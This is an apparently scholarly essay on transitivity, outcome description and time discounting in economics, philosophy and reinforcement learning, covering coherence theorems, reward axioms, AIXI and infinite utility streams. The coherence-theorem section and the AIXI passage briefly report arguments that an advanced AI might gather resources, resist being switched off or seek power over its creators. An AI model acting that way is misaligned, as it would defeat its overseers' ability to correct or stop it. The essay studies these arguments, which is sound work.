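Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, tried to do without a substantive rule. Suppose Maurice distinguishes staying home with cowardice from staying home without it. He prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never act on this preference, because staying home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is on offer. Dreier calls it a non-practical preference and thinks Maurice can discover whether he has it by imagining the choice without the cowardice. Maurice is consistent if he would then stay home, but irrational if he would still go mountaineering, or if his choices go in a circle only because he never noticed.

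Mamou objects that this test fails reasonable people. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but her odd option is Rome, because going there when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She would rather ski than stay at home, with or without cowardice, so she fails the test that Maurice passes. Dreier has a fairly good answer: split the Rome option instead. The test is then whether she would choose Rome without the homesickness over home, and she probably would, since she loves the city. Mamou foresees such an amendment and complains that people would have to check many imaginary comparisons before they could call themselves rational.

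Filipović's objection is harder to answer. Herb can easily have the extra preferences that Dreier asks for. He likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault, so he may well prefer that outcome to Volkswagen, and anyone else with circular preferences can add whatever imaginary ones they need. The test rules out circular preferences only in people who lack these extra ones, such as someone whose preferences are circular by oversight. Transitivity then has some content again, but only about attitudes that no choice could reveal. Dreier's test therefore does not refute Broome's claim that a moderate Humean must permit every pattern of practical preferences.

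### Whose job is the description?

Mamou thinks Broome expects too much of decision theory. A decision theorist starts from a description of the options and assumes that it contains everything the agent cares about. Maurice can describe his options with three outcomes or with four, but he can't claim that both descriptions are complete. His preferences are circular, and therefore irrational, if the three-outcome description is complete, but they are consistent if he needs the fourth outcome. Transitivity constrains his preferences in both cases, because he may not change the description after learning whether they satisfy it.

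In a well-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that threatened 600 people. When told that one programme would save 200 people and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, most people picked the first. When told that 400 people would die under one programme and the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would, most picked the gamble. The two pairs of programmes offer the same chances of the same numbers of deaths, described differently, so economists usually call these choices inconsistent. Mamou points out that to do so, they must assume that people care only about how many live and die. The assumption is plausible, but it comes from outside the theory of choice.

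Mamou would leave such questions to a separate theory of how to represent decisions, and admits that the argument against Hume might recur there. Filipović thinks it would. If the description of a decision has to include everything that matters to Herb, it has to include his feelings about Volkswagen, and his preferences are then consistent. A theory that excluded those feelings would need a reason for ignoring something he cares about.

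Filipović prefers to describe outcomes coarsely, so that staying home is the same outcome whatever Maurice turned down. Money pumps work only with coarse outcomes, because people can't trade "home without cowardice". Even if home with cowardice and home without it count separately, making four outcomes, and Maurice's preferences are transitive, a trader can take his money. Maurice pays to exchange mountaineering for Rome, then pays again to exchange Rome for home. When the trader offers mountaineering once more, he pays a third time to avoid being a coward. Broome calls this "sharp practice", like stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him, because the offer itself spoils his evening at home. Filipović replies that the trader hasn't used any knowledge that Maurice lacks. Whether or not the trader acts fairly, money pumps can't justify transitivity for finely described outcomes if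 people with transitive preferences lose money too.

If outcomes are described coarsely, however, Maurice's preferences are circular again. Filipović accepts this and gives up the idea that rational agents must have transitive preferences in every situation. A person who takes the first acceptable option, for instance, can have circular preferences without ever cycling through the options. Transitivity is then required only in certain situations, and Filipović says the work of identifying them is far from finished.

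### The dispute over coherence theorems

Researchers who worry about advanced AI have had much the same argument. Some appeal to what they call coherence theorems, which are supposed to prove that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility will follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. They argue that a sufficiently advanced AI would avoid such strategies, so it will maximise expected utility. They then infer that it will be goal-directed, and perhaps that it will gather resources and resist being switched off.

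Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that maximising utility does not imply having goals. In Grace's restatement of his argument, a creature that just twitches on the ground may have a utility function that returns 1 if it makes exactly those twitches. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about every possible history of behaviour, since an agent could always value its actual history above the alternatives. So an argument that coherence leads to dangerous goals needs a further premise about what the AI's utility function covers.

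Grace herself disagrees with Shah and thinks that coherence creates pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, she concedes that anything can count as a maximiser, but replies that this is seldom a good way to think about it, and that when it is, the thing's behaviour will look goal-directed, at least to whoever is using the model. This seems right about prediction. We can write down the twitching creature's utility function only after watching it twitch, so the function doesn't help us guess what the creature will do next.

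The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked an earlier step. He went through the theorems that people cite and argued that none of them shows what they want. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences over gambles meet four conditions, and their theorem has nothing to do with exploitation. Dutch book arguments do identify agents who will accept bets that are certain to lose, but these arguments restrict degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes at the start that the agent's preferences are transitive and complete. (They are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.)

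Thornley thinks sensible agents may have incomplete preferences. Someone may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may not settle the matter, as it would if they were indifferent. A trader could perhaps get this person to swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, leaving them a dollar poorer. Thornley's remedy is never to choose anything one likes less than something one has already turned down. The person then keeps the album, which goes against none of their preferences because they didn't prefer the egg to it. They can't be exploited in this way, even though no utility function represents their preferences.

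The remedy doesn't help the agent with the three swaps. To follow it, they would have to refuse the last offer even though they prefer it to what they have. Thornley's point therefore doesn't defend circular preferences. Nor does it contradict Shah's view that every agent's behaviour maximises something, because the two are asking different questions. Shah asks what could fit an agent's behaviour when the outcomes are as detailed as we like, while Thornley takes the outcomes as given and asks about the agent's preferences among them.

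*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, another online post, answers the triviality objection by limiting what the agent values. An agent moves between states for a fixed number of steps, with no uncertainty, and only the state it finishes in has any value. Suppose it can get from any state to any other, but its policy is always to stay where it is. If this policy is optimal, A must be at least as good as B, because an agent that starts in A finishes there when it could have reached B. By the same reasoning, B must be at least as good as A. This is true of every pair of states, so the policy is optimal only for an agent that doesn't care where it finishes.

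An agent that always swaps A for B, B for C and C for A also fails this test. After three steps it has whatever it started with, so its policy could be optimal only if the three objects were equally good, and in that case it has wasted three dollars. The proof assumes there are no rewards along the way. If we can add them, we can again make any policy optimal by rewarding each step the agent takes.

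Another answer, from the discussion below the post, is that developers will train AI systems to be efficient with resources that people care about and can measure. A system that is efficient with money won't pay three dollars to end up where it started. A commenter asks why we should expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to have preferences restricted in this way. The reply is that a system which makes and carries out long-term plans must behave as if it were maximising something far away from itself. That is plausible for such systems, but it is a claim about what they will care about, and it doesn't follow from coherence alone.

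### Cake today and cake tomorrow

If Ada cares only about the final state, she can't be impatient, because everything she cares about happens at one date. To discuss time preference, we have to include dates in the description of outcomes, which we can do in two ways.

Suppose Ada gives cake today a utility of 1 and cake tomorrow a utility of 0.8. We can describe these as two different goods, one of which she likes more, as she might like chocolate more than vanilla. Or we can describe them as the same good on two dates, with a discount factor D(1) of 0.8. Her choices are the same under both descriptions, but we call her a discounter only under the second.

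By Broome's rule, cake today and cake tomorrow are different outcomes only if it is rational to care which of them one gets. A believer in temporal neutrality thinks it isn't, other things being equal, and a defender of time preference thinks it may be. They need to settle that dispute before they can agree on whether the two are the same outcome, so neither can defend or condemn discounting just by asserting an answer to that question.

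The description also affects what counts as a change of mind. On Monday, Ada would rather have two slices on Thursday than one on Wednesday. On Wednesday, she takes the one slice. If we label the slices by date, she has reversed her preference. If we label them by delay, she may have had the same preferences all along, favoring one slice now over two tomorrow, but two slices in three days over one in two days. The argument that a trader could exploit her depends on labeling the slices by date.

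### What the open model still forbids

Once we have fixed how outcomes are described, the model rules out many combinations of preferences. Suppose Ada's outcomes are foods with dates attached. If she prefers cake today to cake tomorrow, and cake tomorrow to fruit today, she must prefer cake today to fruit today. If cake tomorrow has a utility of 0.8, fruit today 0.6 and nothing 0, she must also prefer a 90 per cent chance of cake tomorrow to fruit today, since 0.9 × 0.8 is 0.72. She could have weighted the dates in any way, but these preferences follow from the weights she has.

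A theorist who wants no substantive requirements has to let the agent's own concerns determine how the options are described. This restricts preferences more than it may seem. If Herb wants only a good return, he doesn't care for its own sake what the alternative to Fiat was, and his preferences are circular. If he does care about that, he is as odd as Garfield but consistent. He buys the same shares in either case, so Broome is right that his choices alone can't show him to be irrational. A moderate Humean can accept this by judging what people care about and treating their choices as evidence of it.

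This standard is weaker than the one many economists had in mind when they checked people's choices for consistency. Herb may not know which version of himself he is, and if he is clever he can always claim to be the second. An economist who sees only his purchases has to assume that some differences don't matter to him, as does anyone who tries to infer preferences from behaviour. If we watched the three swaps, we would probably guess that the agent was confused. That guess would be based on what we know people usually enjoy, and it might be wrong about this agent.

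## Restrictions built into formal models

Anyone can see and dispute an economist's assumption about what matters to Herb. Theorists also make assumptions, for mathematical convenience, about what agents care about. These are harder to notice, and some of them concern time.

### Goals as sums of rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a program learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, its reward. Its designer usually wants it to maximise the expected value of

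r0 + d·r1 + d²·r2 + ...

where rt is the reward after t steps and d is a discount factor below 1. This is the discounted utility formula with exponential discounting and with rewards in place of utilities. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count this way of discounting among the field's habits.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed, in his reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as maximization" of an expected total reward. Researchers call the reward a Markov reward when it depends only on the latest observation and action, as it normally does.

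Some ordinary goals can't be expressed by giving each outcome a fixed reward and discounting later rewards. Suppose Ada will eat two meals, each either cake or fruit, and wants one of each in either order. Let c be the reward for cake, f the reward for fruit and d the discount factor. She prefers cake then fruit to cake twice, so c + df > c + dc, which means f > c. But she also prefers fruit then cake to fruit twice, which means c > f. No pair of rewards satisfies both, because the value of each meal to Ada depends on the other. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) discusses a case with the same structure. The usual remedy, which again means splitting outcomes, is to include the first meal in the agent's second observation, so that cake after fruit can earn a different reward from cake after cake. If someone judges a life by its overall shape, an observation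 may need to contain the whole life so far.

The formula also excludes discount rates that change with the delay. As before, let Ada prefer one slice of cake now to two tomorrow, but two in three days to one in two days. Let one slice be worth 1 and two slices v. Her first preference requires 1 > dv, and her second requires d³v > d², so that dv > 1. No single d satisfies both. (Strotz's question, whether such a person will keep to her plans, is a separate one.)

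### A walk along a cliff

Discount rates might also vary with the agent's situation. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines a walker who will follow a cliff for ever. There are three parallel paths, and the walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis assigns these utilities:

| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the high path for ever | 50 |
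| Stay on the middle path for ever | 0 |
| Stay on the low path for ever | 100 |
| Start in the middle and jump down at once | 80 |
| Start in the middle, walk one step, then jump | 70 |
| Start high and jump down twice at once | 70 |
| Start high, walk one step, then jump down twice | 60 |

These preferences don't seem irrational, but no Markov reward with a fixed discount factor d fits them. Let M be the reward for a step along the middle path and H the reward for a step along the high one. Walking one middle step and then following a plan worth 80 has a utility of 70, so M + 80d = 70 and M = 70 − 80d. Similarly, H + 70d = 60, so H = 60 − 70d. The difference M − H is therefore 10(1 − d). Staying in the middle forever is worth M/(1 − d) and staying high forever is worth H/(1 − d), so the middle path is worth exactly 10 more for any d below 1. When d is 0.9, for example, the two plans are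 worth −20 and −30, but the walker actually values staying high 50 more than staying in the middle.

The utilities fit if the discount factor can depend on where the walker is. Suppose a step along the high path earns 25 and multiplies later utility by 0.5, while a middle step earns nothing and multiplies later utility by 0.875. Staying high for ever is then worth 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + ... = 50, and a high step followed by the plan worth 70 is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, as required. Caring less about the future because one is on a high path may resemble the way people stop thinking about next month while on holiday, though it may seem odd. If that is a preference, the standard formula can't express it.

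Pitis even allows factors above 1, provided that the future is discounted in the long run. Suppose the high path multiplies later utility by 1.2, but each step carries an even chance of slipping to the middle path, where the best plan is worth 80. The value U of trying to stay high then satisfies U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80), which has the finite solution U = 182.5.

This would matter little for an agent that always found the best plan. Pitis proves that for any fixed d below 1, some reward function gives the best plan its true utility in every state. But that reward function may rank inferior plans in the wrong order, as it does with the high and middle paths. This matters for an agent with limited abilities, which may have only inferior plans to choose from.

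### What a reward signal requires

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when a Markov reward can represent an agent's preferences. They consider preferences between gambles over finite histories and state five axioms:

1. Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
2. Transitivity: the agent's ranking never goes in a circle.
3. Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.
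4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, whatever the two histories are.

The first four conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for expected utility. Preferences meet all five conditions if and only if they have a utility function with u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where h is the rest of the history. The multiplier γ(t) can differ between experiences, so this formula can represent the cliff walker's preferences. The standard formula also assumes that γ is constant. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, likewise found that representing an agent's preferences may require a multiplier as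 well as a reward.

Ada's wish for one cake and one fruit breaks the fifth axiom. She prefers fruit to cake after cake, but cake to fruit after fruit, and multiplying one fixed difference by positive numbers can't produce both preferences. Her preferences about slices also break the axiom, since adding two empty days before both options reverses her choice.

If we drop the fifth axiom, the reward hypothesis becomes true but trivial. We can define the reward for each new experience as whatever it adds to the utility of the history so far, and the rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. But whoever computes the reward may have to remember everything that has happened. The fifth axiom therefore saves memory. It is hard to see the axiom as a requirement of consistency, since Ada doesn't contradict herself by wanting a varied diet.

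The other axioms also exclude things people ask for. Abel and colleagues point out that completeness leaves no room for values we can't compare, and some philosophers think happiness and justice are such values. Independence rules out some goals that include a constraint. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average safety score at zero or above. Plan A earns 1 and scores 0, plan B earns 3 and scores −1, and plan C earns nothing and scores 1. The firm prefers A to B, because B breaks the safety rule. But it violates independence by preferring an even chance of B or C, which on average earns 1.5 and scores 0, to an even chance of A or C, which on average earns 0.5. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example.

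### Utilities over whole histories

One response is to stop using rewards, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) do for AIXI in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. It considers every environment that a program could describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. Wyeth and Hutter replace the reward sum with a utility function over whole histories of the agent's actions and percepts (inputs). They do this partly for safety, because an agent that maximises reward would arguably seek power over its creators whatever rewards they chose. They also write that decision theory should allow "as wide a class of utility functions as possible", and suggest that this may be better for modelling human cognition.

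With the wider class of utility functions, we have to decide how to treat histories that stop. Some of AIXI's hypotheses make no predictions after a certain step. If we interpret this as the agent's death, the utility function must assign a value to a life that ends there. We can also interpret it as ignorance about what happens next. In the version of this approach that Wyeth and Hutter study most closely, the agent then assumes the worst possible continuation.

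Their proof that a best policy exists requires the utility function to be continuous over histories, rather than over probabilities as in the fourth axiom. This means that a long enough beginning of a history fixes its utility as closely as we like. To show what can go wrong without continuity, they describe an action that pays only once, and pays 1 − 1/t if the agent first takes it at step t. Suppose the action is pressing a button. Without discounting, pressing at step 10 pays 0.9, pressing at step 100 pays 0.99, and never pressing pays nothing. Pressing one step later always pays more, so there is no best policy. The utility function is discontinuous at the history in which the agent never presses. That history is worth 0, but one that matches it for a million steps and then includes a press is worth almost 1.

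### Why concern for the future must fade

A continuity condition limits what an agent can care about if the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts.

Let ε (epsilon) be any small positive number, and call the beginning of a history unsettled if two of its continuations differ in utility by ε or more. Suppose there are unsettled beginnings of every length. Shortening an unsettled beginning leaves it unsettled, so the unsettled beginnings form an infinite tree. Only finitely many branches leave each point, because there are finitely many actions and percepts. By Kőnig's lemma, the tree therefore contains an endless path, which is a history whose beginnings are all unsettled. But by continuity, some beginning of that history fixes the utility to within ε/3, so no two of its continuations can differ by ε or more, which is a contradiction. There is therefore a step N by which every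 beginning is settled, and nothing that happens after step N can change the utility of any history by ε or more.

In mathematical terms, the space of histories is compact, and a continuous function on a compact space is uniformly continuous. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, rewards after the first 459 steps make up less than 1 per cent of the largest possible total.

The finite number of percepts matters. If the first percept could be any whole number n, and the agent cared only about what it did at step n, its utility function would be continuous, but no single N would work for every n.

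The fading can be as slow as we like. The agent may care more about next year than about today, and N may be a billion years away. The discounting does not have to be exponential either. If utility is a sum of rewards between 0 and 1 with weights D(t), it is continuous exactly when the weights have a finite total. Hyperbolic weights have no finite total. For example, when k is 1, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. Continuity therefore excludes an agent who lives for ever and either discounts hyperbolically or weights all her rewards equally.

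This restricts what an agent can care about. Any doubt that the distant future will arrive belongs in the agent's beliefs, which AIXI represents separately from the utility function. The argument above concerns only the utility function, so it applies even to events the agent is certain will happen.

A best policy can exist even when the utility function isn't continuous. Suppose Ada will live forever and vows never to eat meat again. She gives a history a utility of 1 if she keeps the vow and 0 if she ever breaks it. Breaking it in a million years would be as bad as breaking it today, so her utility function isn't continuous. Yet she has a best policy, which is never to eat meat. On a compact space, a weaker condition than continuity guarantees a maximum. If a sequence of histories matches a given history for longer and longer, and their utilities approach some value, the given history must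 have at least that utility. Ada's utility function meets this condition, unlike the one in the button example.

Even in the button example, the agent's preferences may not be at fault. Someone who can have any sum of money they name also has no best choice, but we would not conclude that wanting more money is irrational. The agent can press at step 100 and come within 0.01 of anything it could have gained by waiting longer.

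### Utilities without a limit

A continuous utility function on a compact space also has a highest and a lowest value. This excludes an agent for whom more is always better by the same amount. If every biscuit adds one unit to Ada's utility and she doesn't discount, one biscuit a day forever and two a day forever both have infinite utility, so the totals can't represent her preference for two.

Discounting doesn't keep total utility finite if utility grows fast enough. With a discount factor of 0.8 a day and utility that grows by 25 per cent a day, each day's utility has the same present value, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so the total is again infinite. Uncertainty can also produce an infinite total, even without any delay. Suppose Ada tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if this takes n tosses she wins something worth 2ⁿ units of utility. The chance of that outcome is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible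 number of tosses adds 1 to her expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Bowling and colleagues avoid such sums by considering only gambles with finitely many outcomes.

### Treating all times alike

Economists met these problems when they tried to rank endless streams of utility, with one number for each generation. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers 2014) sets out five conditions from Tjalling Koopmans, who began this work in 1960. Small changes in each generation's utility should not drastically change a stream's rank. The first generation's utility should sometimes affect the ranking. Trade-offs between some generations should not depend on how well off the others are. Removing a shared start from two streams should not change their order. Raising some generations' utility without lowering any other's should never make a stream worse.

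Together, these conditions imply exponential discounting with a factor below 1, although none of them is explicitly about impatience. Roughly, the condition on trade-offs means the ranking can be written as a weighted sum, the condition on shared starts makes each weight the same fraction of the one before, and the infinite sum converges only if that fraction is below 1. Koopmans said that he had an ethical preference for neutrality between generations, but he accepted discounting because of the mathematics. He described the disadvantage to distant generations as "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin."

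The conflict has a short proof under Wyeth and Hutter's kind of continuity. Suppose a single cake is equally good for Ada on any day. Then the histories in which she gets it on day 1, day 2, day 3 and so on all have the same utility. The later the cake comes, the longer its history matches the one with no cake, so by continuity these utilities must approach the utility of no cake. Since they are all the same, each must equal the utility of no cake.

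Economists often treat two streams as close if no generation's utility differs much between them. A cake in a million years is then not close to no cake, so the short proof fails, but the conflict remains. Diamond studied both kinds of closeness in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965). He showed, in a result he credited to Menahem Yaari, that even on the economists' measure no complete and continuous ranking can both treat generations alike and satisfy strong Pareto. A ranking treats generations alike if it is indifferent when two of them swap places, and it satisfies strong Pareto if it prefers any stream that is better for someone and worse for no one. Shinotsuka used a third, more technical notion of closeness in *Equity, continuity, and myopia* and found that an impartial and continuous preference can't put any path above any other.

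Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity in 2003 and asked only for a number for each stream, with higher numbers for better streams. They showed that this is also impossible, even if every year is simply good or bad. We can list all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order and match the first with year 1, the second with year 2, and so on. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let X(r) be the stream in which a year is good if its fraction is below r, and bad otherwise. Let Y(r) be the same stream with one bad year made good. Y(r) is better, so there is a gap between its number and X(r)'s. If s is greater than r, X(s) has infinitely many good years that X(r) lacks, so it also beats Y(r), if necessary after we swap two years of Y(r), which doesn't change its number. The gaps for different values of r therefore don't overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there can be no more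 gaps than fractions. But there is a gap for every real number between 0 and 1, and there are more of these real numbers than fractions.

The proof shows that real numbers cannot represent such a ranking, but it does not show that the ranking is incoherent. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings with both properties exist. However, nobody can use one. Lauwers and William Zame independently showed that no explicit rule defines such a ranking. We know that one exists only through mathematical principles that don't tell us how it ranks particular streams.

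### Rationality or mathematics?

These theorems would show that rational agents must discount only if rationality required completeness, continuity and the other assumptions. Nakamura (2025), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, argues that continuity and completeness are "not merely technical". Because we can measure utility only roughly, a ranking should not change drastically when utilities change slightly. This is a good reason to want the economists' kind of continuity, but it doesn't support continuity over histories, which treats even a catastrophe as a small change if it comes late enough. Only someone who already cares less about distant events would agree that the change is small.

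Lauwers would give up completeness, and sees an incomplete ranking as the result of taking an unbiased position. A well-known example of such a ranking is the overtaking criterion, which ranks one stream above another if its running total stays ahead from some date onwards. Bowling and colleagues use a similar rule to compare policies over endless time. It ranks two biscuits a day above one a day, although both totals are infinite.

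The difference can be large. In an example from Lauwers, each generation can take 0.25 units of utility from a forest for ever, or n generations can take 0.1 each and the next n can take 1 each, after which nothing is left. If we scale discounted totals so that a constant 0.25 counts as 0.25, the second plan is worth 0.1 + 0.9b − b², where b = dⁿ and d is the discount factor. This reaches 0.3025 when b is 0.45, which is more than 0.25, so a discounter destroys the forest. The best n is about 79 with a discount factor of 0.99, and about 798 with 0.999. A more patient discounter therefore destroys the forest later, but still destroys it. Preserving the forest is better by the overtaking criterion. If n is 79, its running total is ahead from the 348th generation onwards.

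The overtaking criterion can't compare streams that keep exchanging the lead. It is also less impartial between years than it looks. It ranks a stream with a good year every second year above one with a good year every third year, even though each has infinitely many good and bad years, so we could turn one into the other by rearranging the years. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) shows that no assignment of numbers to streams preserves the criterion's ranking, whichever notion of closeness we choose.

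Nakamura keeps completeness and continuity but weakens the Pareto condition. The resulting criterion ranks streams by their long-run average, where one exists, and agrees with discounting in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1. But no finite stretch of time affects the long-run average, so a million years of misery followed by endless contentment has the same average as contentment throughout.

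Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, require only that a stream get a higher number than another if it is never worse and is better in all but finitely many periods. An impartial numerical ranking can meet this condition exactly when the possible utility levels contain no sequence that is endless in both directions, like the positive and negative whole numbers. In their ranking for the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, the stream with fewer periods at the lowest level ranks higher, and the next level up is used to break ties. But two streams that both have infinitely many periods at the lowest level tie, even if every second period in one of them is excellent.

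A finite horizon avoids all these compromises. If Ada's history can last at most T days, she can add up her utilities with equal weights, and her ranking will be complete, continuous, impartial and sensitive to every day. She doesn't need a fixed T. If there is a 1 per cent chance each night that there will be no tomorrow, a biscuit t days away gets a weight of 0.99ᵗ in her expected utility, and the total is finite. The arithmetic is the same as for exponential discounting, but this is only as-if discounting, because the weights come from her beliefs and would change if she learned that she was safer than she thought.

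This solution doesn't work for AIXI, because its hypotheses include worlds that never end. If one of those worlds gives a reward of 1 at every step, the expected undiscounted total is infinite, even if AIXI assigns that world a tiny probability.

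## Must time preference be consistent over time?

Exponential discounting can keep infinite sums finite, but economists' better-known reason for preferring it is that its rate is constant. They usually accept any rate, however steep, as long as it stays the same for every delay. As the economists Rizzo and Whitman put it, the "red flag of irrationality" is inconsistency of discount rates, not a rate above zero. By this standard, Ada may give next year's toothache half weight, as long as she gives a quarter to toothache in two years and an eighth to toothache in three. If her rate falls as the delay grows, economists expect her to change her mind.

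### Seventy dollars or eighty

Suppose a firm lets Ada choose between $70 on day 7 and $80 on day 8. To set aside borrowing and saving, assume each dollar gives her one unit of utility on the day it arrives. She discounts hyperbolically, with D(t) = 1/(1 + t).

On day 0, the $70 is worth 70/8 = 8.75 to her and the $80 is worth 80/9 = 8.89, so she plans to wait for the $80. On day 1 both sums are worth 10, and from day 2 onwards she prefers the $70. On day 7, the $70 is worth 70 and the $80 is worth 80/2 = 40, so she takes the $70. When the money is a week away, waiting one more day reduces its value to her by a ninth, which the extra $10 makes up for, but waiting from today until tomorrow halves its value.

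Suppose instead that she discounts exponentially, by a factor of d per day. On day s, the two sums are worth 70d^(7−s) and 80d^(8−s), so the later sum is worth 80d/70 times as much as the earlier one, whatever s is. She wants the $80 on every day of the week if d is above 7/8, and the $70 on every day if d is below 7/8, so her preference never reverses, even if she is very impatient.

### Strotz's condition

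Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when people who keep reconsidering their plans will go on confirming them. He imagined someone who has a fixed stock of goods to use up over a period and faces no uncertainty. At each date τ (tau), this person wants the largest possible total of

D(t − τ) × u(consumption at t, t)

over all dates t. The weight D depends only on how far away a date is. Utility may depend on the date itself, so champagne can be worth more on a birthday.

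The best plan spreads consumption so that a little extra consumption has the same discounted value at every date. As time passes, the delay until each date shrinks. The plan remains best only if the weights of any two remaining dates keep the same ratio. For neighbouring dates, this means that D(t + 1)/D(t) must be the same at every delay, so D(t) = d^t. Strotz proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient. It allows d = 1, which is no discounting. He also extended the result to utility functions that depend on past or later consumption in complicated ways, provided that neither the utility function nor the constraints change with the date of the decision.

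The result covers every choice a person could face. Someone who doesn't discount exponentially will reverse their preference in some of those choices, but perhaps not in any they actually face. Callender compares the exponential weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 with the weights 1, 0.5, 0.24, which are not quite exponential. If the periods are long enough, a person with the second set of weights could die before the difference mattered.

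Strotz supposed that most of us are born overvaluing the near future, but he did not conclude that only exponential discounters are rational. He saw "nothing patently irrational" in being at odds with oneself over time, as long as one takes the conflict into account. He even thought it rational to abandon yesterday's best plan when it is no longer the best today.

### Three rankings

Experimenters often ask people on a single day about both a near pair of rewards and a distant pair. If someone would take $70 today over $80 tomorrow, but $80 on day 8 over $70 on day 7, they call it a preference reversal. Yet this person has not changed their mind about anything. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties that are easy to confuse here. We can define them for Ada with three rankings:

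- P is her ranking, on day 0, of $70 that day and $80 the next day.
- Q is her ranking, on day 0, of $70 on day 7 and $80 on day 8.
- R is her ranking, on day 7, of $70 that day and $80 the next day.

| Property | What we move | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | The rewards | P and Q |
| Time invariance | The rewards and the day of the decision | P and R |
| Time consistency | The day of the decision | Q and R |

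(The full definitions cover all rewards and dates.) If two of these pairs match, so does the third, so any two of the properties imply the other. If Ada prefers the $70 in P and the $80 in Q, she violates stationarity, and her choice in R must differ from one of them. She might take the $70 on day 7, which would be a change of mind. She might instead keep waiting for the $80, which would violate invariance but keep her consistent. Strotz assumed an invariant discount function by making its weights depend only on the delay. The distinction matters for experiments because about half of the people in Halevy's study who changed their minds had stationary preferences.

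Stationarity has little appeal as a requirement in its own right, and the philosopher Schwarz thinks it has none. Ada's wish for a varied diet violates it, because adding a meal of cake at the start can change which meal she wants next. But her later self wouldn't disagree with her earlier self about the menu.

Uncertainty can break stationarity too. Suppose Ada doesn't discount at all, but the firm that owes her money is either sound, and will never fail, or shaky, with an even chance of failing each night. She thinks these equally likely. The chance that the firm survives one night is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, so $80 tomorrow is worth $60 to her, and she would rather have $70 today. The chance that it survives seven nights is about 0.504, and eight nights about 0.502. So $70 on day 7 is worth about $35 and $80 on day 8 about $40, and she plans to wait. If the firm is still open on day 7, she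 will be over 99 per cent sure that it is sound, and she will still choose to wait. Her preferences violate stationarity and invariance, yet she keeps to her plan. This is only as-if discounting, but on day 0 she would give an experimenter the same answers as the hyperbolic discounter.

### New tastes and new officials

Invariance also fails when people's tastes change. Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, shows how to separate such changes from discounting. In the model, the decision-maker at each date applies their current utility function to all future outcomes and weights the results by delay. The model could describe one person growing older or a public office passing from one official to the next.

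Webb considers choices about when to have an improvement, such as whether to go from a bad outcome to a good one between 2040 and 2045 or between 2050 and 2060. Successive officials who share a discount function will weigh the two periods in the same way at the same distance, even if they disagree about which outcomes are good. Given some technical conditions, Webb proves that decision-makers use a fixed schedule of discount weights if and only if shifting the periods and the date of decision by the same amount leaves these comparisons unchanged. The schedule has a constant rate if and only if shifting the date of decision alone also leaves them unchanged.

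American government guidance recommends discounting future benefits at a constant 2 per cent a year. British guidance recommends 3.5 per cent for delays of up to 30 years, 3 per cent for delays of 31 to 75 years, and 2.5 per cent after that. If each rate applies to the years in its own band, a British official choosing between a benefit 40 years away and one that is 3.2 per cent larger and 41 years away will prefer the later one, because the rate for the extra year is 3 per cent. Twenty years later, the benefits are 20 and 21 years away, the rate for the extra year is 3.5 per cent, and the official's successor will prefer the earlier one.

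An American official would never switch for this reason. But a new American official with different tastes may still cancel a predecessor's project, even though both discount at 2 per cent, because a constant rate makes them agree only about how much each year counts.

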